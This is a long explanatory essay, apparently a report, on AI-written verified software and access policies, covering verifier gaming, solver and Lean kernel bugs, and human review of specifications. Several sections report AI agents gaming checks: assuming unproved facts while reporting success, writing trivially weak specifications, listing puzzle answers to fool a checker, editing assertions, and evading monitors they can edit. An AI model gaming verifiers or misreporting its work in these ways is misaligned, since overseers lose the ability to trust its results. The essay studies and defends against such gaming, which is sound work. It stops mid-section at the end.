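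Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language with its own verifier. In code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, an agent swapped two inputs used to calculate the encryption keys. The verifier accepted the code because it was checking for faults such as overflows, and no specification covered the order of the inputs. The error was found when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The swap looks like an honest mistake, since the correct order would also have passed.

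In another episode from the same project, an agent couldn't prove some facts about an encryption algorithm, so it added them as assumptions and reported success. This shortcut did make it easier to pass the verifier, but a human reviewer noticed it.

Many cases are harder to classify. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes an agent's contribution to a mathematics project. The checker accepted 21 supporting theorems, but none helped prove the intended result. The agent had misread a number in the project and spent several turns on lemmas based on that error. The paper doesn't attribute this to intent.

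Researchers compare models trained with different rewards to learn whether training encouraged a shortcut, because a single case can't show this. Reinforcement learning rewards any output the verifier accepts, regardless of why it passes. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model wrote specifications for existing Dafny programs and earned a reward when Dafny could prove that the program met the specification. The model learned to write weak specifications that passed trivially. The researchers also tried a reward that required each specification to be at least as strong as a trusted reference.

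### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, give the clearest evidence that training can cause gaming. They gave models 1,000 puzzles, each describing several trains and the direction each one travels. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions. In a very small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

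The checker tested only whether an answer gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so an answer could pass by listing the directions, as in "train0 goes east." To detect this, Helff and colleagues rechecked each answer on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a statement about train0 doesn't.

GPT-5-mini took no such shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the highest (83 according to the paper's table). Longer reasoning also led it to find more real rules, raising its success rate on the hardest quarter of the puzzles from 8% to 44%. The smaller GPT-5-nano took a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 did so on four of all 1,000.

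Some shortcuts were harder to spot. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule but listed the individual cars of the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal shortcuts, but the format could also be explained by the fact that GPT-5 had been told to give a rule.

A verifiable reward is one that a program calculates by checking the answer. None of the models that the researchers classed as trained without such rewards took shortcuts, though the researchers had to guess how OpenAI had trained its models. Training on verifiable rewards doesn't always lead to gaming, since two open OLMo-3 models with this training also took no shortcuts, although a version with longer training took 13.

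Helff and colleagues tested the cause directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles, one with the original checker and one with a checker that used renamed puzzles. With the original checker, the reward and the model's real performance began to diverge after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the checker.

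### Which checker errors do the most damage

Every checker makes errors, but not all of them lead to gaming. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of error in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They used access policies with ten inputs, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and 124,416 possible input combinations. A model had to explain why a policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program worked out which facts had actually determined the decision.

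Suppose a policy blocks a request because the record is sealed. A good explanation cites only that fact. One faulty checker rewarded any explanation whose facts were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that also cited the doctor's role, the time of day and the network address would pass. The table shows the true quality of a 4-billion-parameter model's explanations after training with different rewards. The score before this training was 0.731 out of 1. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

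| What the reward measured | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact true reward | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The same, but with one rule missing from the policy | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| The same, but misreading 5% of the cited or uncited facts at random | 0.821 |
| The same, but misreading 30% at random | 0.641 |
| Only whether the model named the right decision | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

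The model trained with the last reward learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three mattered. In the first run, its reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. Heavy random noise did similar damage, but the model also scored poorly on the noisy reward. The checker with a missing rule did little harm because it still ranked good explanations above bad ones most of the time.

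The size of the effect is uncertain. In the original experiment, the true score was 0.218 lower with the padding reward than with the exact reward. In ten further runs with other software and settings, it was 0.017 to 0.096 lower, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why the results differed.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found a similar pattern across 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. An error that a model can trigger at will is much more dangerous. When a checker wrongly accepted every answer containing a particular word, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

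These conclusions rest on a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

### Evidence from formal tools

Experience with formal tools gives less reason for confidence than a survey that Gupta and Joshi cite, which argued that models cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. The problem is often in the software around the checker or in what the checker was asked to verify.

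*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 630 C programs. Each program contained an assertion, and the model had to add annotations that would let a verifier prove it. The models returned the whole program, so they could also change the code or the assertion. Excluding answers that changed either one lowered success rates by about 20% on average.

That figure includes harmless edits as well as gaming. In one case, a model rewrote a variable as a named constant, which Xu and colleagues attribute to coding habit. In another, a model changed an assertion that every element of a list must be zero so that some elements could be one. Unlike GPT-5-mini's score on the train puzzles, the scores of models that reasoned before answering generally fell less when these edits were excluded. This may be because many of the edits were slips, which careful reasoning can reduce.

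Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, has a small central program, called the kernel, that checks each step of a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a fault, since fixed, in the software around the kernel. The fault let an incomplete proof appear to succeed without the usual warning, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on it.

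Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much such proofs can inflate a score. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of that model on 659 university competition problems, using a Lean version that still had the fault. For every accepted proof, they had Lean list the unproved statements it depended on:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Solved after the audit |
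|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts appeared to solve five more problems but really solved only one more. Two other provers in the experiment produced no proofs that passed the verifier without solving the problem, so this behavior was specific to one model. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search method, which may have just given the model more chances to produce such proofs.

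A Lean proof can also be valid but prove the wrong thing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problem statements. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults. Of these, 398 were confirmed mechanically, including cases of contradictory assumptions. Statements weaker than the original problem inflate scores, while unprovable ones lower them. When the team corrected 20 unprovable statements, two provers that had solved none of them solved three and two, respectively.

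The evidence on Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, concerns gaps in proofs rather than gaming. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026), AI agents were given detailed written guidance and asked to verify code for linked lists. Each run left between 0 and 46 `assume` statements unproved. Two runs with none relied instead on eight axioms, which are also unproved, so counting only one kind of assumption can mislead. Anyone can find these gaps by searching the files, and the guidance allowed temporary assumptions. Leaving them in would be gaming if an agent did it to get past the verifier and presented the proof as complete.

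None of these studies documents gaming in AI-written access policies or cloud configurations. Arunkumar and colleagues come closest, but their models explained policy decisions and did not write policies. Jana and colleagues trained a model to write Terraform files, but they scored the results with the same kinds of check that supplied the reward, so a file that gamed the checks would have counted as a success.

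The risk probably depends on how the check works. A Cedar policy that listed the clinic's current doctors by name would resemble a list of eastbound trains. The solver would reject the policy because it also considers doctors who aren't on the list. Testing an AI-written Rego rule on only a few sample plans gives less protection, because the rule could pass by matching the names in those plans.

### Defences

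The main defences address different faults:

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A specification the model can't edit | Weakening or deleting a requirement | Gaps in the original specification |
| A ban on new assumptions | Assuming what the model should prove | Exceptions that the work really needs |
| Independent rechecking | Relying on a fault in one checker | Faults that both checkers share, and a wrong specification |
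| Hidden variants of the task | Answers that fit only the visible cases | Shortcuts that also work on the variants |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, combined several of these in training. Their models had to write a program, along with the annotations the verifier needs to prove that it meets a given specification. A separate audit compared the returned specification with the original and looked for assumptions and code excluded from verification. Its result took priority over the verifier's:

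```
2 to 3       complete proof, specification unchanged
0 to 1       partial proof, specification unchanged
-1 to 0      specification changed
-1.5         nothing submitted
-2 or less   something assumed or excluded from the proof
```

Without partial credit, a model that can't yet complete a proof would get the same low score for every honest attempt. The partial score counts how many required facts the verifier could prove. Ma and colleagues fixed the list in advance, so a model could not raise its score by choosing easier facts to prove.

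After training, the share of test programs that passed verification rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs. With a reward that gave credit only for complete proofs, the share reached 71.0%. On tasks based on real Python projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%, but the verifier checked a model of the behaviour each change required, not the change itself. When the agents also had to supply the change, the share of changes that passed the projects' own hidden tests also rose, from 59.6% to 72.5%, but a verified model did not guarantee a working change.

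Fixing the specification also fixes its omissions, so a refund function that moves no money could still pass.

A ban on assumptions is simple only where the work never needs exceptions. The agent in Philipp's project used assumptions to get past the verifier. When instructed not to, it began marking sections of code as outside the proof, which had the same effect. Philipp could not ban that as well, because code that handles network connections needs it, so a person still has to review each use. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, instead rejects any proof that depends on axioms outside a permitted list. It also limits which parts of the files an agent may edit.

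Independent rechecking exposed the incomplete Lean proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) extends the idea with programs that recheck the answers of solvers and verifiers. Each program was developed with a machine-checked proof that it is sound. AI agents wrote the programs, the proofs and the specifications behind them, so somebody still has to judge whether the specifications are right.

Rechecking only some of the time may not be enough during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a trusted checker had to replace the faulty one on every second step to keep accuracy from collapsing. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that triggered the error.

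Hidden variants catch a shortcut when they change something the shortcut depends on. Renaming the trains catches a model that lists the eastbound trains by name, but the renamed puzzles keep details such as colour and length. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars, and that list would pass both the original check and the renamed one without stating a general rule.

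One useful way to test a proof is to change the problem so that a good answer should fail. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces the conclusion of a Lean theorem with an arbitrary one and reruns the same proof. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added the check after finding such a contradiction in a formal statement whose translation back into English had seemed faithful. The check can't detect assumptions that are consistent but wrong.

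## What must be trusted besides the proof

Even the clinic's faulty policy passed one check honestly, because the solver found that no request could open a sealed record. That verdict is about a formula, however, and the clinic wants to protect a record in a database. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verifier's verdict to hold in the running system. For this verdict, it includes:

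| Part | What it must do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Read the policy text as its author meant it | It misreads a pattern or a pair of brackets |
| Translation | Produce a formula with the same meaning as the policy | The formula leaves out a case |
| Solver | Answer "unsatisfiable" only when no values fit | It misses a request that opens a sealed record |
| Engine | Decide each real request by Cedar's rules | It looks up a group wrongly |
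| Application | Ask Cedar about the action it is going to perform | It asks about a different action |
| Data | Describe the records accurately | Nobody has marked the record as sealed |

A proof about a Terraform configuration would also rely on an accurate model of the cloud, which doesn't exist. Cedar's developers have worked mainly on the engine and the translation.

### Testing the engine against a model

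AWS wrote Cedar's production engine in Rust. In 2024 its engineers judged that tools for verifying Rust could not yet handle the code, so they also wrote a short model of the engine and validator in Lean and proved properties of the model. For example, they proved that a request is denied whenever a forbid rule matches it, and that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the model has 1,673 lines, while the Rust code has 15,693, including a parser that the model leaves out.

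A proof about the model applies to the Rust code only if the two behave alike. To test this, AWS generates millions of random policies, requests and data stores, runs both programs on them and looks for differences. Each test runs for six hours a day. Other tests cover the parser. One of them prints a policy, parses the result and checks that the policy hasn't changed.

The engineers found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs. The random tests found 21 more, ten of them through differences between the model and the Rust code. In some of those cases the model was wrong. For example, it rejected a valid form of network address. The tests also missed at least nine bugs, all since fixed. One was in the Rust code for `in`, the operation that tests group membership, so it could have affected who got access. Another made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random tests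 were very unlikely to generate such an input, but the engineers found the bug when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

### What SymCert proves

The original proof that Cedar's translation into logic is correct was on paper and covered only part of the language. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, replaces it with a machine-checked proof in Lean for the whole language. The proof also covers the code that turns a solver's answer back into a readable counterexample. For an analysis that asks whether a policy refuses everything, the theorem amounts to this:

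```
If      the solver is correct, and
        the analysis reports that the policy refuses every request,
then    Cedar's model refuses every request,
        for all well-formed data that fits the schema.
```

A companion theorem establishes that any counterexample the analysis reports is real. The work took about 158 person-hours for the models and 505 for the proofs, and the proofs caught subtle bugs in the translation. Once this was done, Torlak could define five analyses, including inclusion and equivalence, and prove them correct in one working day. When Cedar later added dates and times, a developer new to Lean extended the proofs in eight days.

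The theorem is about the Lean version, but AWS's production service uses a Rust port, which AWS checks against the Lean version every day by random testing. Cedar (2025) says that the core of the public Rust library follows the Lean model directly, but its front end does not. AWS claims that the proof makes analysis results "exactly match" a policy's behaviour in production, which is more than the theorem establishes.

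The condition about well-formed data is also easy to break. It requires every user, record or group that the policy or data mentions to be present in the entity store. Suppose the clinic's application fails to load a sealed record before sending Cedar a request for it. The forbid rule then causes an error, so Cedar ignores it and allows the request under the AI-written permit rule, which doesn't check the record. The solver's result is still correct, because it says only that no well-formed data permits this. An application can prevent the problem by refusing any request for which a rule causes an error.

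### Rechecking the solver

SymCert assumes its solver, cvc5, is correct. When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the policy on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect unless the solver also writes a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

Suppose the clinic has two permit rules, one for doctors on the patient's list and one for on-call doctors, and both require an unsealed record. Let L mean that the first rule matches, C that the second matches and S that the record is sealed. A request that opens a sealed record would have to satisfy all four of these statements:

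```
1.  L or C              at least one rule matches
2.  not L or not S      the list rule needs an unsealed record
3.  not C or not S      the on-call rule needs an unsealed record
4.  S                   the record is sealed
```

A certificate that no such request exists needs only two steps:

```
5.  not L               from 2 and 4
6.  contradiction       from 5, 1, 3 and 4
```

Finding the steps of a proof can take a long search in a large problem, but checking them requires no search because each step lists the lines it depends on. The checker can therefore be small enough to verify. Certificates for SMT solvers are more complicated because they also have to justify arithmetic and any earlier simplification of the formula.

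*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* extends the solver z3 to write such certificates. Verified checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 Rust packages. The project's fast verified checker for purely true-or-false formulas was about as fast as the best unverified one. *Lean-SMT* (2025) reports that a separate checker, Ethos, confirmed 98% of the solver cvc5's proofs on a set of standard problems. Cedar could adopt this kind of check, which would move most of the trust from a large solver to a small program.

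A solver can also return "unknown", which Cedar's solver interface allows for, or run out of time, as sometimes happens with Certora's prover. A deployment system should treat both results as failures. If it blocked only policies with a known counterexample, an AI system could get a policy through by making it too complicated to analyse, and training that rewards deployment might encourage this. Treating both results as failures also blocks some correct policies until somebody simplifies them or examines them by hand.

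### Faults in solvers and proof checkers

Solvers are large programs, and researchers regularly find bugs in them. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used language models to write programs that generate test formulas, and found 45 bugs in the solvers z3 and cvc5. Developers confirmed 43 and had fixed 40 by publication. Not all such bugs lead to false approvals; one made cvc5 reject a valid solution.

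The dangerous kind of solver bug makes a solver report "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports this fault in four solvers, including z3, and soundness faults in three proof checkers. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug that could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs. These programs let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Cedar's formulas don't use the affected part of cvc5.

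Lean's kernel is much smaller than a solver, but in July 2026 two people showed that it could accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) considered the consequences limited because an attacker would already need a hostile program running alongside the kernel, and such a program has simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

Ramana Kumar found a more serious bug. With AI assistance, Kumar produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. The bug also affected comparator, the tool Lean (2026) recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the report.

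Independent rechecking came close to failing here as well. Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explain that the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel. Nanoda didn't share the official kernel's fault, but the old version had an unrelated one that the same proof exploited. The current version was safe. Another kernel, lean4lean, did share the official kernel's fault because its developers had ported the relevant code from it. Lean (2026) now promotes a site where anyone can submit a kernel. Disagreements between kernels can expose bugs, though the benefit depends on how independently people wrote them.

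The August release fixed five soundness bugs, including the two from July, according to Lean (2026). Two of the five could also get past comparator when no outside checker was in use. A month later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept. The cause was a fault in a string function outside the kernel, which the firm found while using GPT-5.6. Some Lean proofs settle a claim by running compiled code, so the compiler must be trusted too.

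The kernel bugs pose little threat to Cedar's proofs, because somebody would have to build a proof specifically to exploit them. They matter more when the proof comes from an AI system rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted.

### Faults around verified software

In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The agent ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program depends on. It also found that a malformed file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. One of the library's main theorems establishes that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and neither fault contradicts it.

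Even a verified checker can print the wrong verdict. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes a test in which the developers of a checker swapped the commands that report success and failure in an early version. The altered program still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The developers have since brought the choice of verdict within the proof, but the few lines that print it must still be trusted.

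OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a similar problem in a package that connects Cedar to web applications. The package and the web framework could interpret the same request differently, so Cedar could authorise one action while the application performed another. This let ordinary users reach functions meant only for administrators.

Two other flaws were in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use the engine. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes how the engine could treat ordinary data as a reference to a user or resource, and OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) describes how outside input could become part of a policy. Both score 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Developers have fixed all three flaws. None was in the core that AWS modelled in Lean, and a proof about the clinic's policy would have remained true throughout.

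### When the running system changes

A verdict also covers only one policy and schema, but the clinic's system keeps changing. Changes to the data can alter who gets access, but they don't invalidate the verdict, because the solver has already considered every well-formed data store. In Torlak's example of an online school, everyone may take an introductory course until somebody adds it to the "Premium" category, after which users without a premium plan may not. Likewise, if a receptionist adds Dr Osei to Ms Haddad's list of doctors, even the corrected policy lets Dr Osei read her record. The policy still meets its specification, but access to the record depends on who may edit the list.

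Other changes bypass the policy altogether. A reporting tool might read the clinic's database directly without asking Cedar, or an engineer might edit the live policy after the check. Software can monitor some of these differences better than others:

| Difference | What software can detect | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deploys an unchecked policy or engine | The live files don't match fingerprints recorded at the check | Whether the recorded files were the right ones |
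| The data isn't well formed | A reference is missing, or a rule causes an error | Whether a well-formed entry is true |
| Someone changes a group or a patient's list | Who made the change, and which requests it newly allows | Whether the change was justified |
| The application asks Cedar about the wrong action | The action Cedar approved differs from the one the application logged | Actions that the application doesn't log |
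| A program reads records without asking Cedar | A database read has no matching Cedar decision | Reads from backups or exported copies |

These monitors must also be trusted, and an AI agent that can edit them can defeat them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* attaches a manifest to each program, listing what its proof takes on trust, and a tool compares the manifest's unproved assumptions with the code. When the developers planted faults to test the whole system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools enforcing the process let faults through in six places. The developers fixed these, but the tools still run under the same user account as the agents, and no outside party yet signs the manifests or ties them to the exact program that runs.

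## What people still have to review

Suppose the clinic has corrected its policy, the solver has found no fault, and every part of the trusted base works. Somebody still has to judge four things:

- the vocabulary: whether each patient's list of doctors reflects who is treating that patient
- the specification: whether anyone else, such as an on-call doctor, should have access
- the assumptions: whether the application really loads every record before it asks Cedar
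- the change itself: whether doctors should read records through this application at all.

Verification saves people work only if judging the specification is easier than reading the policy. That depends on how long the specification is, how often it changes and how well people can read it.

### How long the specification is

In the music app example from Vatsa and colleagues' AutoCedar paper, the requirements produce four short conditions and a policy with four rules, each restating one of the conditions. The reviewer also has to approve the schema and the map of which sentence affects which requests, so approving the specification takes at least as much reading as approving the policy would. The benefit comes later, when a requirement changes. If the reviewer decides that only an album's own producer may download its tracks, they have to approve one condition and one new field, and the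 other conditions stay as they are.

A standing rule saves reviewers much more work. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes reference policies that typically have two statements, one allowing actions in general and one denying whatever the organisation wants to prevent. In its example, the second statement stops developers from handing certain powerful roles to other services, which could give the developers access they shouldn't have. A security team can review those two statements once, then compare any number of AI-written policies with them.

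A large program's specification can be much shorter than its code. Cedar's Lean model, which leaves out the parser, is about a tenth as long as the Rust code. The share-value property that would have exposed the fault in Balancer fits on one line. But nobody wrote that line before the attack, so a short specification can still be hard to think of.

### How well people read specifications

Short specifications can also be hard to judge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 people on specifications of 17 to 49 symbols in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times. Each participant saw 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

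Participants' errors leaned towards approval. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but misjudged most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. The programmers Kaufman and Murali studied had the same weakness with assertions. An administrator with this habit would approve a policy after thinking of one request that it handles properly.

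Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The game was artificial and the task was new to everyone, so these figures don't predict how an administrator would do with a familiar system. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues describe, students on a formal methods course did better with Z, another specification language. They interpreted 79% of logical implications correctly, but only 63% of incomplete operations.

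There is little other evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment with software engineers and AI models. One specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory. The experiment has no results yet.

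### Why preference is not accuracy

Vatsa and colleagues asked 14 people to compare policies from AutoCedar with policies that a language model had written directly. Each participant saw some requirements, a request for access and excerpts from both policies, without knowing which system had produced which, and said which policy handled the request better. Participants chose AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 answers and the other policy in 8, and answered "tie" or "neither" in the other 8. The preference for AutoCedar was stronger for healthcare software (52 of 56) than for a school gradebook (30 of 42).

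The participants' explanations mentioned real faults, such as overly broad permit rules, so they evidently read with some care. But the study didn't score their answers against a correct decision, and the better of two policies can still be wrong. AutoCedar was also compared with a weak alternative, since the directly written healthcare policy had decided only about a quarter of the requests correctly in a separate test. And because each person gave seven answers, the effective sample is smaller than 98.

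Other studies also suggest treating preference and accuracy separately. Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications as formulas, decision trees and English text. Participants tended to prefer the English versions but judged them no more accurately. Plain English removes unfamiliar symbols, but the reader still has to consider every case. *SoK* (2023), a review of tools for writing access policies, recommends guided writing in natural language. It cites an experiment in which 36 policy authors rated guided writing 4.9 out of 7 and unguided writing 3.8, but those ratings measured satisfaction, not whether the policies were correct.

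### Summaries, differences and examples

A tool can instead work out what a policy permits and show people the result. PolicySummarizer, described by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, does this for cloud access policies. It translates a policy into a formula and then into a finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the strings that represent permitted requests. It then uses the automaton to derive a regular expression, a pattern that matches the name of every resource the policy gives access to.

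This pattern is exact but often unreadable. In one example, a musician blocks all files except the songs and lyrics in two folders, and the pattern runs to more than 4,000 characters. A language model shortens it to one line. Because the model may change the meaning, PolicySummarizer counts the names, up to a fixed length, that each pattern matches:

```
similarity  =  names that both patterns match
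               ─────────────────────────────────────────
               names that at least one pattern matches
```

If the score is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the long pattern instead. With a threshold below 1, the tool can show a summary that contains a serious error. If a policy opens 1,000 files and the summary omits one, the score is 0.999, even if that file holds the clinic's passwords. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for high-assurance reviews.

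Tests of the tool covered 746 policies for AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, using the best of five attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model. The short pattern matched the exact one in 689 cases, but in 34 the two had almost nothing in common. The tool can also summarise the difference between two versions of a policy. For 340 changes that added access, it described the new access exactly in 88% of cases and got it completely wrong in 7%.

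In a user study, 41 software engineers and graduate students examined policies as raw text and then with PolicySummarizer. In one task, the policy had several narrow rules and one broad rule that opened every storage bucket. In the other, participants compared two policies that looked different but permitted the same requests.

| Task | Correct with raw text | Correct with summary |
|---|---|---|
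| List everything the policy opens | 61% | 100% |
| Name something it opens outside the expected bucket | 71% | 85% |
| List the access that the rewrite added (none) | 44% | 95% |
| List the access that the rewrite removed (none) | 39% | 93% |

Everyone saw the raw text first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the last figure to about 70%. More importantly, the summaries largely supplied the answers. A solver can prove that a rewrite changed nothing, and participants only had to read that result. The study shows that people can learn from a summary what a policy permits, but it didn't test whether they would notice if the policy permitted something unwanted.

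PolicySummarizer would also miss the clinic's mistake, because it describes which resources a policy makes accessible but not who can access them. If every patient has at least one doctor, each unsealed record is accessible to someone under both the faulty policy and the corrected one, so their summaries would be identical.

A solver can find a request on which two readings of "their own patients" differ, such as Dr Osei asking for Ms Haddad's record, and the administrator can then choose between the readings. Siu and colleagues propose both showing people examples and asking them to choose between specifications, which might counter the tendency to approve whatever they are shown, but they haven't tested either idea. In another study they reanalysed, people judged single examples more accurately than Siu and colleagues' participants judged whole specifications, but the people judging examples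 had training and only two possible answers.

### A second AI as reviewer

An organisation could also have a second AI system review the specification. In AutoCedar, if a model reviewer still flags problems in the map of the requirements after three rounds, a model from a different family makes the final decision. A model reviewer spares the administrator many small decisions but isn't a dependable substitute. In Vatsa and colleagues' tests, where models did most of the reviewing, about one in ten finished policies still had a wrong target.

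Adding AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of 100 wrong specifications. If a second reviewer also misses a fifth, independently of the first, about 4 would get past both. But if 15 of the 20 got through because an ambiguous sentence misleads both models, the second reviewer would miss at least those 15 too. Using models from different developers may reduce this overlap, but it can't remove an ambiguity in the requirements.

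A convincing explanation can also hide an error. In the experiment where models described AWS policies and rebuilt them from the descriptions, Vatsa and colleagues also had each model describe the rebuilt policy. For reasoning models, the two descriptions were 91% to 96% similar on average, but the policies were equivalent in only 36% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. An AI reviewer that compared the descriptions could therefore approve a policy that permits different requests from the original. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that AI judgments of program specifications are easy to obtain but cannot establish how one specification relates logically to another.

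An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approvals, as with GPT-5's counterexamples for smart contracts, because Cedar can check whether the policy permits the request the reviewer cites. The administrator then only has to decide whether the clinic wants to permit it.

### Approving changes automatically

People can spend more time on risky changes if they don't have to review the ones a solver can prove harmless. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) recommends that security teams automatically approve policies that meet their standards and look more closely at the rest. One check uses Zelkova to compare a new policy with an old one. In an example from AWS, the old policy lets people start and stop only the servers tagged with their own names, and the new one fails the check because it drops that condition. Another check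 looks for specific actions, such as switching off activity logs. AWS (2024) added checks for public access and access to critical resources.

These checks can run on every proposed change, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, if the analyser can't determine whether a policy grants new access, the check fails so that a person can examine the policy. The analysis covers only the text of the policies, so it can't determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation.

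Some companies already work this way. In a customer statement published by AWS, the software company GoTo reports that findings from these checks automatically start an approval process, and that handling times have fallen from days to minutes. USAA, a financial services company, uses the service to review public and cross-account access before deployment. Netflix described an earlier version of the idea in 2020, in which its ConsoleMe tool used Zelkova to apply low-risk permission requests, according to AWS's *Untangling multi-account management with ConsoleMe*. These accounts all come from AWS's own site, and none includes figures for how many changes passed automatically or how many of those later caused problems.

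The clinic could adopt rules like these:

| Result of comparing the new policy with the old | What happens |
|---|---|
| It permits the same requests | Automatic approval |
| It only removes access, and nothing on a list of required access | Automatic approval, with a notice to the administrator |
| It removes required access | The AI system has to correct it |
| It adds access | A person reviews the added requests |
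| The solver gives no answer | A person reviews the policy |
| The schema, the list or these rules change | A person reviews the change |

As in AutoCedar, the list of required access sets the minimum access a policy must allow. The AI system must not be able to edit the list or the rules, or it could approve its own changes.

If each automatically approved version permits no more than the one before, none can permit more than the last version a person reviewed, as long as the schema stays the same. But an error in the reviewed version can also persist. If an administrator had approved the clinic's original policy, every equivalent rewrite would pass automatically, while the correction would need human review because it also adds some access.

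How much reviewing this saves depends on how many changes add access. Vatsa and colleagues tested difference summaries on 546 pairs of policies, and in 174 of them, about a third, the second version added no access. They made most of those policies by altering real ones, so the share in ordinary work could be quite different. That share would probably be high for an AI system that tidies up old policies and low for one that sets up new services, which usually need access that nobody has granted before.

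## Does the pattern of checked proofs carry over from mathematics?

Mathematicians now rely on AI-written proofs that nobody has read in full. In September 2026, Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reported that an internal Anthropic model had produced a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the same division of labour worked at the clinic, an administrator could approve a short statement without reading the policy. Whether it can work there depends on whether the clinic shares the features of mathematics that make it possible.

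### Why people can rely on proofs they cannot follow

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version with a small mistake in it:

```
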